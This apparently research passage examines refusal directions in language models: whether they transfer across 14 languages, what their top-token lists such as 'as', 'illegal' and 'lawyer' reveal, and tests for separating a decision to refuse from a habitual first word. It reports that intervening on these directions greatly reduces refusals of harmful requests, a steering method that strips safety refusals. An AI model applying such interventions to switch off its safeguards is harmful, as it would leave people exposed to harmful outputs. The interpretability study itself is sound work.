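If a refusal direction worked only by making "I" or "Sorry" more likely, it should have little effect in languages whose refusals open with other words. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, 2025) tested this with requests translated into 14 languages. To choose directions, they made a separate list of refusal openers for each language, using tokens that often began answers to harmful requests but not to harmless ones.

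Intervening on the refusal direction from English greatly reduced refusals in all the other languages where the models normally refuse. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked just as broadly in the three models tested. Yoruba is a weaker test because those models answered 57% to 83% of harmful Yoruba requests even before the intervention.

Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to refusal vectors that are nearly parallel across languages. This makes it unlikely that the directions act mainly through English words. They could still act on words directly, since one direction can raise openers in several languages at once. Kazei's direction did this, with Chinese forms of "as" high on a list that came from English questions. But a direct effect would need to cover the usual openers of 14 languages, so a representation that the languages share seems a more natural explanation.

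That shared representation could be of harmfulness, the decision to refuse, or both. Wang and colleagues found that models often separate harmful from harmless requests poorly in languages other than English, and they think this is why the models fail to refuse some harmful requests. On that account, the direction is much the same in every language, but harmful requests in some languages don't move the activation far enough along it. This is at least as consistent with the direction representing harmfulness as with it representing a decision to refuse.

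### When the words name the refusal

When a refusal vector comes from the last layer, at the token just before the answer, a list of opening words such as "as" and "there" is good evidence about the answer's first word. To test whether the vector does more than choose that word, one can force the same word without the vector and compare the answers. This comparison is informative only if the vector is added before the last layer or at more than one position. Otherwise the vector can affect only the first word, so the answers have to match.

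We can reasonably read the words as naming a decision to decline if they cover several ways of refusing and the vector still works when the model can't use its usual opener. To test the second condition, a researcher could tell the model to begin every answer with "Answer:", or switch to another language, and then add the vector on harmless requests. If the model still declines, the vector controls more than a habitual first word. So far, the best evidence for such control comes from behaviour, especially the transfer between languages, rather than from word lists.

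In other cases the words reflect something other than the opening of the reply or the decision to refuse. "Current" may reflect the subject of the questions, "illegal" the reason for refusing, and "lawyer" the style of the reply. Unrelated fragments are also possible, because safety-refusal directions usually come from the middle of the model. None of these lists is a reason to reject the vector. A fitting word also doesn't show that a vector is a refusal direction. A vector that only represents harmfulness could have "illegal" at the top of its list and, as in Qwen2.5 72B, leave the model answering harmless requests as before.
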